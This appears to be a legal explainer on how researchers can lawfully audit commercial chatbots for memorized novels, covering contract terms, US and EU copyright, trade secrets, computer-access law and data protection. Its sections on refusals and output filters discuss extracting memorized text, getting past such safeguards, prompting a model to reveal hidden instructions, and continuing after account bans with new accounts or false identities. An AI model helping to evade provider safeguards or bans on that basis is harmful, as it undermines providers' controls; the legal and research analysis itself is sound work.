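When the law overrides a clause, that still affects how quickly the provider can act. An immediate suspension may itself breach the contract if the only reason for it is a clause with no legal force. At one prompt every ten seconds, the team's 20,000 prompts would take about 56 hours, so 30 days' notice would give it time to finish the audit and repeat the doubtful results.

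OpenAI's European terms for individuals let the company close an account only if it decides, "acting reasonably and objectively", that one of several grounds exists, such as a breach or a risk of harm to OpenAI or others. If the extraction clause were unenforceable, OpenAI would have to rely on another ground. It might argue that an audit exposes it to harm, but a true finding about its training data isn't obviously the kind of harm that ground is meant to prevent.

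### *Ryanair v PR Aviation*

An unprotected text can be easier to restrict by contract than a protected one. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Dutch company PR Aviation ran a fare-comparison website and automatically collected flight data from Ryanair's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. The Dutch courts found that neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected the data. PR Aviation argued that Ryanair's contract still couldn't take away the freedoms that the Database Directive gives lawful users.

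The Court of Justice disagreed. The directive limits contract terms only for databases it protects, so it did not limit Ryanair's terms, although national law still might. As a result, a company with a protected database has less freedom to restrict its users than one with an unprotected database, which looks backwards.

For the team, the ruling applies most clearly to *Frankenstein*. Copying it requires no copyright exception, so the override rules don't apply. A provider could therefore enforce a ban on extracting *Frankenstein* against the team, even if it couldn't enforce the same ban for a novel published last year. Auditors who choose old books to avoid copyright trouble may weaken their position under contract.

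A provider might also cite *Ryanair* for the narrow reading of Article 7(1), because it has no copyright in the novels, just as Ryanair had none in its data. The comparison is weak because the Court let Ryanair restrict data that fell outside the directive altogether. An in-copyright novel falls within EU copyright law, and the exception applies to it regardless of who the team's contract is with.

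### Preemption in the United States

The US Copyright Act doesn't void contract terms that forbid fair use. Contract law is state law, so auditors challenging such terms have to rely on preemption, the principle that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Section 301 of the Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about whether a contractual promise not to copy creates such a right.

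The facts of *ML Genius v Google* are especially close to an audit. Genius, a website of song lyrics, suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results. It marked them with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, then found the pattern in Google's results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued under its terms of service, which banned commercial copying. In March 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was in substance trying to enforce a right against copying. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023.

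The Seventh Circuit had taken the opposite approach in *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996). It enforced a licence restricting the use of a telephone directory on disc, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who accept it. In *Bowers v Baystate* (2003), the case a provider would cite first, the Federal Circuit enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering software, even though copyright law might have allowed it.

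In *X Corp v Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup dismissed claims that Bright Data, a data company, had broken the social network X's terms by copying and selling public posts. Users own their posts, and X has only a licence to use them. Alsup held that X couldn't use its terms to create a private copyright system that overrode the balance Congress had struck, including fair use. He treated claims about access to X's servers separately, and later let X pursue amended claims that scraping had impaired the servers.

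That distinction would divide a provider's terms much as the European arguments do. Like Genius and X, the provider has no copyright in the text it wants to stop the team from copying, so a court that follows these rulings could find that copyright law preempts a claim that the team saved passages of a novel. A claim that the team overloaded the service or bypassed a safeguard has little to do with copying and would probably survive. But Anthropic's commercial terms require customers outside Europe to arbitrate in San Francisco, and an arbitrator's decision is very difficult to appeal.

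AI companies may end up on both sides of the argument that copyright law preempts terms of service. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, accusing it of breaching Reddit's user agreement by scraping users' posts. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims. A company that succeeds with that defence against a website would find it awkward to argue the opposite against an auditor.

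### Trade secrets

A provider may also call its training data a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information qualifies if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The text of a published novel isn't secret, but a list of the books in a training collection could be, and an audit reveals that list one title at a time.

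The EU Trade Secrets Directive permits people to discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess if they have no "legally valid duty" to limit what they find out. Under its recitals, reverse engineering is lawful unless a contract restricts it, and the law can limit such contracts. If the law overrides the ban on extraction in the terms of service, researchers can argue that they have no valid duty. If the ban stands, the provider has a contract claim and possibly a trade secret claim.

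The team would also have a defence under the directive, which protects people who exercise freedom of expression or reveal wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The team would have a good case if it showed that a provider had lied about its training data, but a weaker one if it published the composition of a lawfully licensed collection.

US federal law also doesn't treat reverse engineering as an "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret, but the scale and method of collection can matter. In *Compulife v Newman* (2020), a competitor used a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. An audit of 100 novels is much smaller and doesn't reproduce a competing product, so it bears little resemblance to *Compulife*. A project that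 tried to reconstruct a provider's entire list of books would be more similar.

### OpenAI's hacking accusation against *The New York Times*

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. It alleged that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples. OpenAI said the prompts were deceptive, exploited a bug and plainly violated its terms of use.

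The newspaper called OpenAI's hacking accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had simply given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its own articles, the standard method in extraction research. Its lawyer said the newspaper was using the product to look for evidence of copying. Even if the newspaper broke the terms, US civil courts don't generally exclude evidence merely because someone breached a contract to get it.

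OpenAI made a better point when it questioned how typical the examples were. A passage that appears only after thousands of attempts is weak evidence that ordinary readers are using ChatGPT instead of buying a subscription. An auditor can address this by also reporting failed attempts, though litigants may prefer not to. In August 2024, a judge in San Francisco ruled that lawyers for authors suing OpenAI could keep their unused prompts confidential as part of their legal preparation. A university team that isn't working for lawyers can't count on that protection.

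The accusation didn't stop the case, and in spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. The news publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, partly to rebut the claim that they had manufactured their evidence. The conversations would show what ordinary users receive. OpenAI objected that sharing them would invade its users' privacy. A magistrate judge ordered the company to hand them over with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

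## Refusals, filters and computer-access law

Some chatbots refuse requests to continue a novel, and some services cut off an answer that has matched a known text for too long. An auditor who gets past such a safeguard may break anti-circumvention law if the safeguard counts as a technical protection measure. The risk under computer-access law depends on whether the auditor had any right to use the provider's system.

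The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes three kinds of safeguard. Providers can train a model to refuse certain requests, add hidden instructions to each prompt, or run separate programs that check prompts and answers. Training and hidden instructions lead the model itself to refuse, while a separate program, or filter, can compare an answer with a list of books and withhold it if too much of it matches.

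### The legal tests for a protection measure

Article 6 of the InfoSoc Directive requires EU member states to protect "effective technological measures" against people who circumvent them knowingly or with reasonable grounds to know. A technological measure is any technology, device or component that normally functions to prevent or restrict acts the rightholder hasn't authorised. It is effective if rightholders control the use of a work through an access control, a process such as encryption, or a copy control mechanism, and it protects the work as intended.

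In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a work. If a measure only restricts copying, the section forbids making or supplying tools to circumvent it, but not the act of circumventing it.

| Question | EU, Article 6 | US, section 1201 ban on circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| What must the measure control? | Unauthorised acts, including copying | Access to a work in copyright |
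| For whom? | The rightholder | The copyright owner |
| How effectively? | It must achieve its aim, but needn't be unbreakable | Users must need "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to get in |

A password is the standard example of an access control in the US, because a user has to supply information to get in.

### Does a filter or a refusal qualify?

The best argument for treating a filter as a protection measure comes from EU law. A filter that withholds long matches is meant to restrict reproduction, and the directive expressly mentions copy controls. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted that a protection measure can be partly in a games console rather than entirely in the game, so it shouldn't matter that a filter is a separate program from the model that memorized the novel. A filter also doesn't have to work every time. In 2023 the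 Regional Court of Hamburg held that the code YouTube uses to disguise the addresses of its video files was effective, even though free software could get past it.

The main objection is that the filter doesn't belong to the novelist. The directive calls a measure effective when rightholders control the use of a work through it, but the novelist didn't install this filter and can't decide whose requests it lets through. The provider may have installed it mainly to avoid being sued by novelists. It would be strange if a law that protects authors' technical controls also stopped people from finding out whether a company had copied the authors' books.

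This objection is weaker if the provider has a licence. Suppose a publisher licenses 5,000 novels for training on condition that the chatbot never outputs more than 50 consecutive words from any of them. The filter then enforces the publisher's condition, and a European court could well treat it as a protection measure. An outside auditor usually can't tell whether such a licence exists.

A refusal by the model itself is a weaker candidate for an access barrier than a filter is, because it is a tendency instilled by training or instructions and depends on how the user words the request. The U.S. Copyright Office cited a test in which one set of safeguards blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests, but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones. The test illustrates how imprecise the boundary is, although its requests weren't about novels.

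Even a filter probably doesn't count as an access control under section 1201 of the US Copyright Act. Access controls admit people who have the right key or password, but no password makes a filter release a memorized novel. A provider could argue that blocking everyone is the strictest form of access control, and that section 1201 defines circumvention broadly enough to include avoiding or bypassing a measure. But a filter that allows short passages and blocks long ones looks more like a restriction on copying, and section 1201 doesn't ban the act of circumventing a copying restriction.

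US courts may soon rule further on whether companies can use section 1201 to guard text they don't own. Techdirt reported that in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's claim against SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results, but allowed Google to refile. Reddit has brought a similar claim against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, although Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts.

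A US court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the total would be $4 million to $50 million if every one of the team's 20,000 prompts counted as a separate act. The court must cancel the award if the defendant is a non-profit educational institution that had no reason to believe it was breaking the law.

Fair use may not be a defence to circumvention under section 1201. Howard-Sukhil (2024), in *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law*, contrasts two appeals court rulings on this point. *Chamberlain v Skylink* (2004) limits section 1201 to access that has a reasonable connection with the rights copyright protects, while *Universal City Studios v Corley* (2001) rejects the fair use defence.

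### Why the EU's relief procedure suits chatbots poorly

EU law provides a remedy when a copyright exception lets researchers mine a work but technical protection blocks them. Rightholders should first offer a solution voluntarily. If they don't, the member state must make sure they give researchers with legal access to the work the means to use the exception. The CDSM Directive applies this rule to both mining exceptions, including for works accessed online under a contract. In Germany, researchers can sue the rightholder for those means, but they still may not circumvent the protection themselves.

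The rightholder's duty to provide access works reasonably well for a university that has bought an encrypted e-book, because the publisher can supply an unlocked file. It doesn't suit a chatbot, because the duty falls on the novelist, who can't switch off the filter. The provider can switch it off but has no such duty, since it isn't the rightholder in the novel.

The provider does own its software, but that doesn't help the auditor much either, because the team wants to mine the novels and the answers, not the program's code. Locks on software also come under the EU's Software Directive, which is aimed at people who circulate circumvention tools or hold them for commercial purposes, rather than at the act of getting past a lock.

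A lawsuit can also easily outlast the model. The team would have to name the novels it wanted to test, so the provider would know which answers to block or correct. If the provider did agree to supply an unfiltered model, the team would depend on help from the company it was checking.

In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a European Commission consultation, Creative Commons asks for a mandatory research exception that neither contracts nor technical measures can override. For the exception to help auditors, its wording would have to bind companies that control access to works they don't own.

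### The 2024 request for an AI research exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the Copyright Office's recommendation. Petitioners must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true (Federal Register, 2024).

In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, the security company HackerOne and a group of academics wanted it to cover AI "trustworthiness" more generally. Their definition included outputs that infringe copyright, so the exemption could have covered a memorization audit. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote that such research was valuable. Film and music groups were among the opponents and argued that the researchers' real difficulty was with terms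 of service.

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusal, although it called the research valuable and probably non-infringing. It gave two main reasons. An exemption wouldn't remove the main obstacle, because a provider could still close a researcher's account or change the model. And what the researchers described probably didn't break section 1201 in the first place:

- **Accounts.** Hacking a login system could be circumvention. Opening a new account after a ban isn't, because the researcher enters valid login details and the system works as intended. Most of the trial courts that had considered valid logins took the same view.
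- **Rate limits.** These require users to hold back, not to supply information. Software that waits when the service asks it to slow down is obeying the limit.
- **Safeguards on content.** These don't control access to a work, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. The Office added that the system processes a cleverly worded prompt just like any other.

The evidence before the Copyright Office included a test for copyright infringement. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, banned Reid Southen after he reported finding what he and Gary Marcus called visual plagiarism. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney closed those too and kept his subscription fees. The Office saw no sign that the company had threatened a claim under section 1201.

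The Office also worried that an unnecessary exemption could harm other researchers by implying that anything it didn't cover was illegal. Although the Office denied the exemption, auditors can now quote its analysis that a model's refusals probably aren't access controls. But courts don't have to follow that analysis, and the Office stressed that the evidence was thin. Its discussion of safeguards mostly concerned harmful outputs, so it didn't consider a filter that a publisher had demanded to protect particular books.

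NTIA, the telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the exemption. It agreed about new accounts and rate limits but saw one exception for safeguards. In its view, a researcher circumvents a measure by prompting a model to reveal hidden instructions it was trained to withhold. A provider could argue by analogy that the model has also been trained to withhold a memorized novel.

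### The text-mining exemption and the next round

A separate exemption lets academic researchers in the United States bypass the copy protection on e-books and films for text and data mining. For e-books, the researcher must work with a non-profit university that owns a lawful copy or has a licence with no time limit, and the university must keep the files secure. The exemption excludes computer programs and collections compiled specially for mining. According to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the 2024 changes also deal with outside researchers' access to existing collections.

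The exemption could save the university team from scanning 100 paperbacks. Using e-books might still be slow, since one scholar told Howard-Sukhil that buying, unlocking and cleaning tens of thousands of them had taken about 1,000 hours. The exemption also covers only the reference texts. The team owns no copy of the chatbot, so the exemption gives it no right to bypass the chatbot's filter.

In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office said on 28 October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It grouped the contested medical exemption and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, opponents until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Renewed exemptions will run from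 October 2027 to October 2030.

Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the Office renewed the exemptions for security research and both mining exemptions. The Office also confirmed to a publishers' association that the academic exemption permits breaking digital locks to compile training data for AI models. A university may therefore unlock e-books to train a model, but still no exemption expressly covers testing whether a company's model has memorized them. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, Stoltz (2026) complains more broadly on behalf of researchers and journalists who need to analyse large amounts of online material.

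### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law on unauthorised access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue, but usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant hadn't exceeded authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he took money to look up a licence plate in a work database. His login entitled him to reach that record, though not for that purpose. A person exceeds authorised access only by entering areas of a computer, such as files or folders, that are off limits to them. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, but didn't decide whether a contract can put an area off limits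 or only a technical barrier can.

A paying customer of a chatbot already has access to the service. When the customer sends a prompt, the provider's own software runs the model and returns an answer. The customer doesn't break into a separate folder to get a memorized novel, which counts against any argument by the provider that a refusal closes off access to it. The provider might still make that argument.

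*hiQ v LinkedIn* (2022) concerned a company that kept collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that this probably wasn't access without authorisation, because anyone could view the pages without a password. The ruling is of limited help to an auditor, since programming interfaces require an account. A trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used false profiles.

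*Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), an earlier ruling by the same appeals court, is more relevant to an auditor who has been told to stop. The court held that breaking a website's terms wasn't enough to violate the CFAA, but that Power Ventures violated it by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had clearly withdrawn permission.

The Justice Department took a similar position in its May 2022 charging policy. Under the policy, prosecutors shouldn't bring a case merely because someone broke terms of service, such as by using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them. But they may treat further access as unauthorised once a company has expressly withdrawn permission, for instance in a written demand that the person received and understood. The policy doesn't bind companies that sue.

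### EU computer-crime law and the German offence

Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish intentional access to an information system "without right" if the person infringes a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Under its recitals, breaking a user policy or terms of service shouldn't lead to criminal liability if it is the only basis for the prosecution. A separate offence covers seriously hindering or interrupting a system, so even an auditor with a valid account shouldn't send so many prompts that the service fails.

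Section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to obtain data meant for someone else by overcoming special protection against unauthorised access. The maximum sentence is three years. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, unless they see a special public interest in the case.

German courts don't require the protection to be strong. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password that was readable in the company's software. The programmer had discovered that the database exposed other customers' data. An auditor therefore can't assume that good intentions or a weak barrier will be a defence.

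### Three auditors

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each test the same 100 novels. Anna uses an account in her own name, pays for her prompts and stays within the traffic limits. Ben does the same until the provider closes his account and tells him in writing to stop. He then continues through a new account. Clara gives an invented name and employer from the start because she fears the provider will treat a known researcher differently.

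| Auditor | Circumvention under section 1201 | CFAA | Section 202a in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, ordinary account | Unlikely | Unlikely, because her gate is open | Unlikely, because the provider sends her the answers |
| Ben, after suspension | Unlikely, on the Copyright Office's analysis | Serious risk, because the provider has withdrawn permission | Uncertain, because he has avoided a block on his access |
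| Clara, false details | Unlikely, on the same analysis | Low risk of prosecution, less certain in a civil case | Probably not, if the provider issued the account to her |

Anna may have broken a ban on extraction, but that is a matter for contract law. If she gets past a filter, the EU question about protection measures arises again, as does the doubt about whether she had lawful access to the answer under the mining exceptions.

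Ben faces the most legal risk, even though his prompts may be identical to Anna's. If he thinks the suspension was a mistake, he should appeal or ask for permission in writing. Asking a colleague to continue in his place would be safer only if the colleague is acting independently and the provider hasn't excluded the whole team.

Clara has a helpful precedent in *Sandvig v Barr* (2020), where researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington held that giving false information in breach of a site's terms wouldn't violate the CFAA. Auditors sometimes have good scientific reasons to hide who they are, since a provider that recognises them could give unusually careful answers. But Clara's position would be much worse if she used a real person's login without permission, or invented an identity to return after a ban. Fraud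 laws could also apply if she used false details to get free credits.

### Does "security research" include copyright?

The Justice Department's 2022 policy tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of that type of computer or service, or of the people who use it.

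An auditor could argue that a model that releases its training text has a security flaw. Few people would disagree if the text were a patient's medical record, and the same test can expose both medical records and novels. Providers have made this argument easier, as when OpenAI came close to describing a vulnerability by accusing *The New York Times* of exploiting a bug to extract the newspaper's articles.

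The difficulty is the auditor's purpose. The university team wants to know whether a provider's account of its training data is true, and its match rates would be just as useful if nobody ever fixed the model, so its work isn't "solely" security research. A novelist's interest in being paid also isn't obviously a matter of users' safety.

NTIA asked the Copyright Office to read its own security-research exemption, which uses very similar words, as covering at least some AI trustworthiness research. NTIA suggested that an infringing output might itself be a security flaw. The Office declined to adopt that reading. Nobody had petitioned to extend the exemption. It applies only to lawfully acquired devices or to systems whose owner or operator has given permission, so it would rarely help someone testing a company's chatbot from outside.

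The prosecution policy does not require such permission, so it could protect a team that really is studying how models leak data and includes novels among its test texts. The team should write down that purpose beforehand and report any weakness it finds to the provider. A study designed only to check disclosures or copyright compliance would have to rely on the CFAA's ordinary limits.

Germany may not offer more protection. In November 2024 its justice ministry published a draft amendment that would excuse people who access a system to find a security gap and intend to report it. A researcher who enters a system to find out which books a company used for training would also have trouble fitting that description.

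## Keeping, sharing and publishing extracted text

When the queries end, the university team has up to 20,000 answers and scans of 100 novels on its disks. Outsiders can check the match rates only if the team keeps this material and shows them some of it, but the team needs a legal basis for every copy it keeps, shares or publishes. That basis depends partly on where the novels came from.

### Bought, borrowed and pirated books

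Buying the novels is the safest choice because it gives the team lawful access under every exception that requires it. Second-hand copies work just as well. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that they bought all the books in their experiments, including 81 test books by 47 authors.

Borrowing from a library is cheaper. The CDSM Directive's recitals recognise "other lawful means" of access besides subscriptions, and a library loan appears to fit. The directive doesn't say that access must last as long as the copy does, although a novelist might object to a team keeping its scan after returning the book. Requiring continued access would prevent anyone from rechecking research after a subscription lapsed. A cautious team could ask the university library to make and hold the scans, since Article 3 covers libraries too. Borrowed e-books are less useful,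 because the US exemption for unlocking e-books excludes time-limited licences.

Two of the studies described earlier used Books3, a pirated collection. A co-author gave Cooper and colleagues access to it, and Ahmed and colleagues kept their copy on a university computing cluster "for research purposes only". Storing the files securely reduces the harm to authors, which helps a fair use argument, but it doesn't change where the files came from. A team in the EU that copied novels from Books3 would lack lawful access however carefully it stored them, and so would any reviewer who received them. US judges disagree about pirated libraries, as *Bartz* and *Kadrey* showed.

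A match with a pirated file is as strong evidence of memorization as a match with a paperback. The pirated files in Books3 have a technical advantage, because several developers trained their models on those exact files. The Books3 copy of the first *Harry Potter* book has British spellings such as "Mum", so a team that scans an American paperback may record a miss where the model has reproduced the British text perfectly. The team can buy the British edition as well, or allow for small differences in spelling. Either way, it should state which edition of each book it used so that others can obtain the same text.

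### What to keep and for how long

For each answer, the team should keep the prompt, the date, the model version, the settings and the number of tries. It should also keep any request number the provider's interface supplies, because the provider could look it up in its own logs. The team should keep refusals and failed attempts too, since a match rate means little without them.

After publication, the team could delete the scans but keep the answers for longer. The scans hold most of the copied text, and anyone can buy the novels again, but nobody can recreate the answers once the provider withdraws the model. Later reviewers would have to find the relevant pages in their own copies, so the team should record page numbers before deleting the scans.

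A university can justify long storage more easily than a newspaper, because only Article 3 lets auditors keep their copies after the mining ends. The German Research Foundation, a large funder, normally expects researchers to keep their data for ten years under its code of conduct. If a provider sues, the newspaper may have another basis for keeping the answers, because the InfoSoc Directive lets member states permit copying for court proceedings.

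### Letting reviewers check the answers

The UK bans researchers from transferring copies, while Germany lets them show copies to people who check the work. A team with reviewers in several countries could keep the files on its own server and let all the reviewers log in to read them without downloading anything. Viewing a page remotely still creates a temporary copy on the reviewer's computer, and no British court has decided whether that counts as a transfer. The team can avoid this question by inviting reviewers to read the files at the university.

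Reviewers can check a random sample of matches instead of reading them all. If a tenth of the reported matches are wrong, a reviewer who checks 30 has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one error. Thirty matches contain about 1,100 words of recovered text. If only one match in 100 is wrong, the reviewer would need about 300 matches, or 11,100 words, for a 95% chance of finding an error. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because the team could otherwise pick its best results.

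This check confirms that the team counted correctly, but not that the chatbot wrote the answers, which a dishonest team could have copied from its scans. A reviewer can test for this by sending some of the prompts from a separate account while the model is still available. The reviewer would face the same contract and copyright questions as the team, but on a much smaller scale.

### Quoting a novel in the results

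In the EU, the quotation exception is the team's best legal basis for printing its three excerpts. Article 5(3)(d) of the InfoSoc Directive lets member states permit quotations "for purposes such as criticism or review". The work must already have been lawfully made available to the public, and the team must name the source and author unless this is impossible. The quotation must follow fair practice and be no longer than its purpose requires.

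The Court of Justice explained these conditions in two judgments of July 2019. *Pelham v Hütter* concerned a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording. The Court described quotation as using an extract to illustrate an assertion, defend an opinion or allow an intellectual comparison, and said that the user must intend to enter into a "dialogue" with the work. In *Spiegel Online v Beck*, a news website had let readers download a politician's entire manuscript. The Court required the quoted work to have a direct and close link to the user's own reflections, and the quotation to be secondary to those reflections.

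A research team that prints 37 words of a novel to show that a chatbot reproduced them is using the quotation to illustrate an assertion. The novelist could object that the team is writing about the chatbot and not engaging with the novel. The team can strengthen its case by discussing the wording itself, for example by explaining why a phrase is too unusual for a model to have guessed. An appendix of 200 passages without commentary would be much harder to defend, because the quotations would not support any discussion.

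*Spiegel Online* also requires that the work was lawfully available in the specific form quoted. The team should therefore quote the published novel and mark where the chatbot's answer differs, which also avoids attributing the chatbot's errors to the novelist. If the answer is identical, the team can quote the published novel and state that the chatbot returned the same words.

A provider's terms may still restrict what the team says about the answers. Article 7(1) of the EU's CDSM Directive overrides contract terms that conflict with certain copyright exceptions, but quotation isn't one of them. The UK's quotation exception, section 30(1ZA) of its copyright act, has conditions similar to the EU's and overrides contrary contract terms. Japan permits quotation under Article 32 of its Copyright Act, which is separate from its rule on minor use with data analysis. In the United States, the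 team would rely on fair use.

### What recent studies released

All three studies published measurements freely and were much more careful with the text.

| Study | Reference texts | What the researchers released | What they held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Books3 | Code, a searchable site with results for each book, and four samples from *Harry Potter* | The rest of the generated book |
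| Ahmed and colleagues | Books3 | Two excerpts from in-copyright novels, full comparisons for two public-domain books, and costs | Long outputs from in-copyright books |
| Liu and colleagues | Bought books | Code, coverage figures and examples in an appendix | The extracted text as a whole, the fine-tuned models and their training data |

Ahmed and colleagues printed two excerpts, from *The Hobbit* and *The Catcher in the Rye*, each 100 to 150 words long. That is enough to show how the chatbots' versions differed from the originals, but only a tiny part of either novel.

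Cooper and colleagues published detailed results while quoting almost no text. Their charts run from the beginning of a book to the end and use colour to show how likely the model is to reproduce each passage. Readers can see which chapters a model has memorized without seeing any of their text. An auditor of a commercial chatbot usually can't get these probabilities, but can still plot where in the book the matches occurred.

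The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows that prompts and match lengths matter most for checking. Because Liu and colleagues released their code, Cooper could see that they had told GPT-4o to use every sentence of a plot summary in order, which the paper didn't mention. That instruction made it more likely that short matches came from the prompt. But Cooper couldn't work out how much of the reported coverage came from short matches, and objected that the paper didn't give the lengths of the matches.

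One version of the paper does break down the covered text by run length. In tests on authors whose books were not used for fine-tuning, runs of only five to nine words accounted for 76.6% of the covered text, and runs of 50 words or more for 5.6%. For *Coraline*, by contrast, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of the book in runs of more than 50 words. Publishing these lengths lets readers tell strong evidence from weak without revealing any of an author's wording.

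Cooper also criticised the lack of cost figures and estimated that the GPT-4o tests alone cost about $11,500. Readers need to know the cost to judge whether anyone would realistically use a method to get free books. Cooper argues that researchers in this field should also disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, because so many now have a stake in the lawsuits.

Whether to notify providers before publication is a separate decision. Ahmed and colleagues borrowed their 90-day wait from software security, where it gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Three of the four providers acknowledged the notice, and the method still worked on some of the systems when the period ended. After receiving notice, a provider could block the tested novels and make an audit's results impossible to repeat, so the team should let a reviewer repeat a sample of the prompts before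 it notifies anyone. The notice can list titles, page numbers and model versions without including any passages.

### Personal data in the answers

A chatbot may also output information about real people, whether from a memoir, the acknowledgements in a novel, or an unrelated web page that the model has mixed into its answer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable living people, even if it is already published.

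The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract that data from it or obtain it through queries, using means reasonably likely to be used. An audit that recovers a stranger's address is therefore evidence that the model isn't anonymous. The opinion also affects auditors who download open-weight models, because storing such a model could count as processing personal data even before they prompt it.

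The GDPR has more flexible rules for scientific research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) list six signs of genuine research:

- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- results that others can verify
- independence
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge
- the potential to contribute something new

A project that shows it meets all six criteria can presume that it qualifies. A commercial company can meet them too, and one example in the guidelines is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university. An audit directed by a novelist's lawyers would have trouble showing independence.

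The team also needs a legal basis for handling the data. Public universities can often rely on a research task set out in national law. Private researchers can rely on a legitimate interest if it outweighs the interests of the people concerned, and the EDPB says research often carries significant weight in that comparison. Health information and other sensitive data require a further justification, such as the person having deliberately made the information public. This may apply to a novelist who describes an illness in a memoir, but it doesn't apply to a relative named in the same chapter.

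The EDPB accepts that researchers may keep personal data for peer review after a project ends, but they must decide beforehand how long to keep it. This approach suits an archive of chatbot answers. A research team has no use for a phone number that appears in the middle of a novel, so it should delete the number and record the deletion. If reviewers need to see the text around a match, the team can give them a version without identifying details.

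According to the EDPB, publishing details that directly identify people is normally appropriate only in certain fields or with their consent. A table that lists match rates beside living novelists' names also contains personal data, but publishing it is much easier to justify because the names are on the book covers and quotation law requires the team to credit the authors. Journalists may have wider freedom because the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, but the exemptions vary by country.

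These rules may change. The EDPB adopted the guidelines in April 2026 as a draft, open for public consultation until 25 June, and planned to finish separate guidelines on anonymisation by the summer, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

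### How little text the team can publish

If 4,000 of the team's 20,000 prompts produce a match, publishing every matching answer would put about 148,000 words online, almost as much text as two novels. The team has several alternatives.

| What the team releases | Recovered text made public | What others can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rates only | None | Whether the conclusions follow from the rates | The counting and the answers |
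| Length and page number of each match | None | The results, if they own the book and the model is still available | The answers, once the model is gone |
| Hashes of the answers | None | Whether the team has changed its files since | That the chatbot wrote the answers |
| Three short excerpts | 111 words | What a match looks like | That the excerpts are typical |
| Controlled access for reviewers | None | Reviewers can recount the matches | The public relies on the reviewers |
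| All matching answers | About 148,000 words | Anyone can recount the matches | That the chatbot wrote the answers |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different code, and nobody can turn the code back into the text. If the team publishes the hashes on the day of the test, reviewers can later confirm that the files are the same.

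A hash doesn't prove that the chatbot produced a passage, though, because the team owns the novels and could calculate the hash without prompting the chatbot. Hashes also hide personal data poorly, because someone could calculate the hash of every possible phone number and look for a match. The team should remove personal details before hashing, and hash each answer separately so that reviewers can still check the others if one is later deleted.

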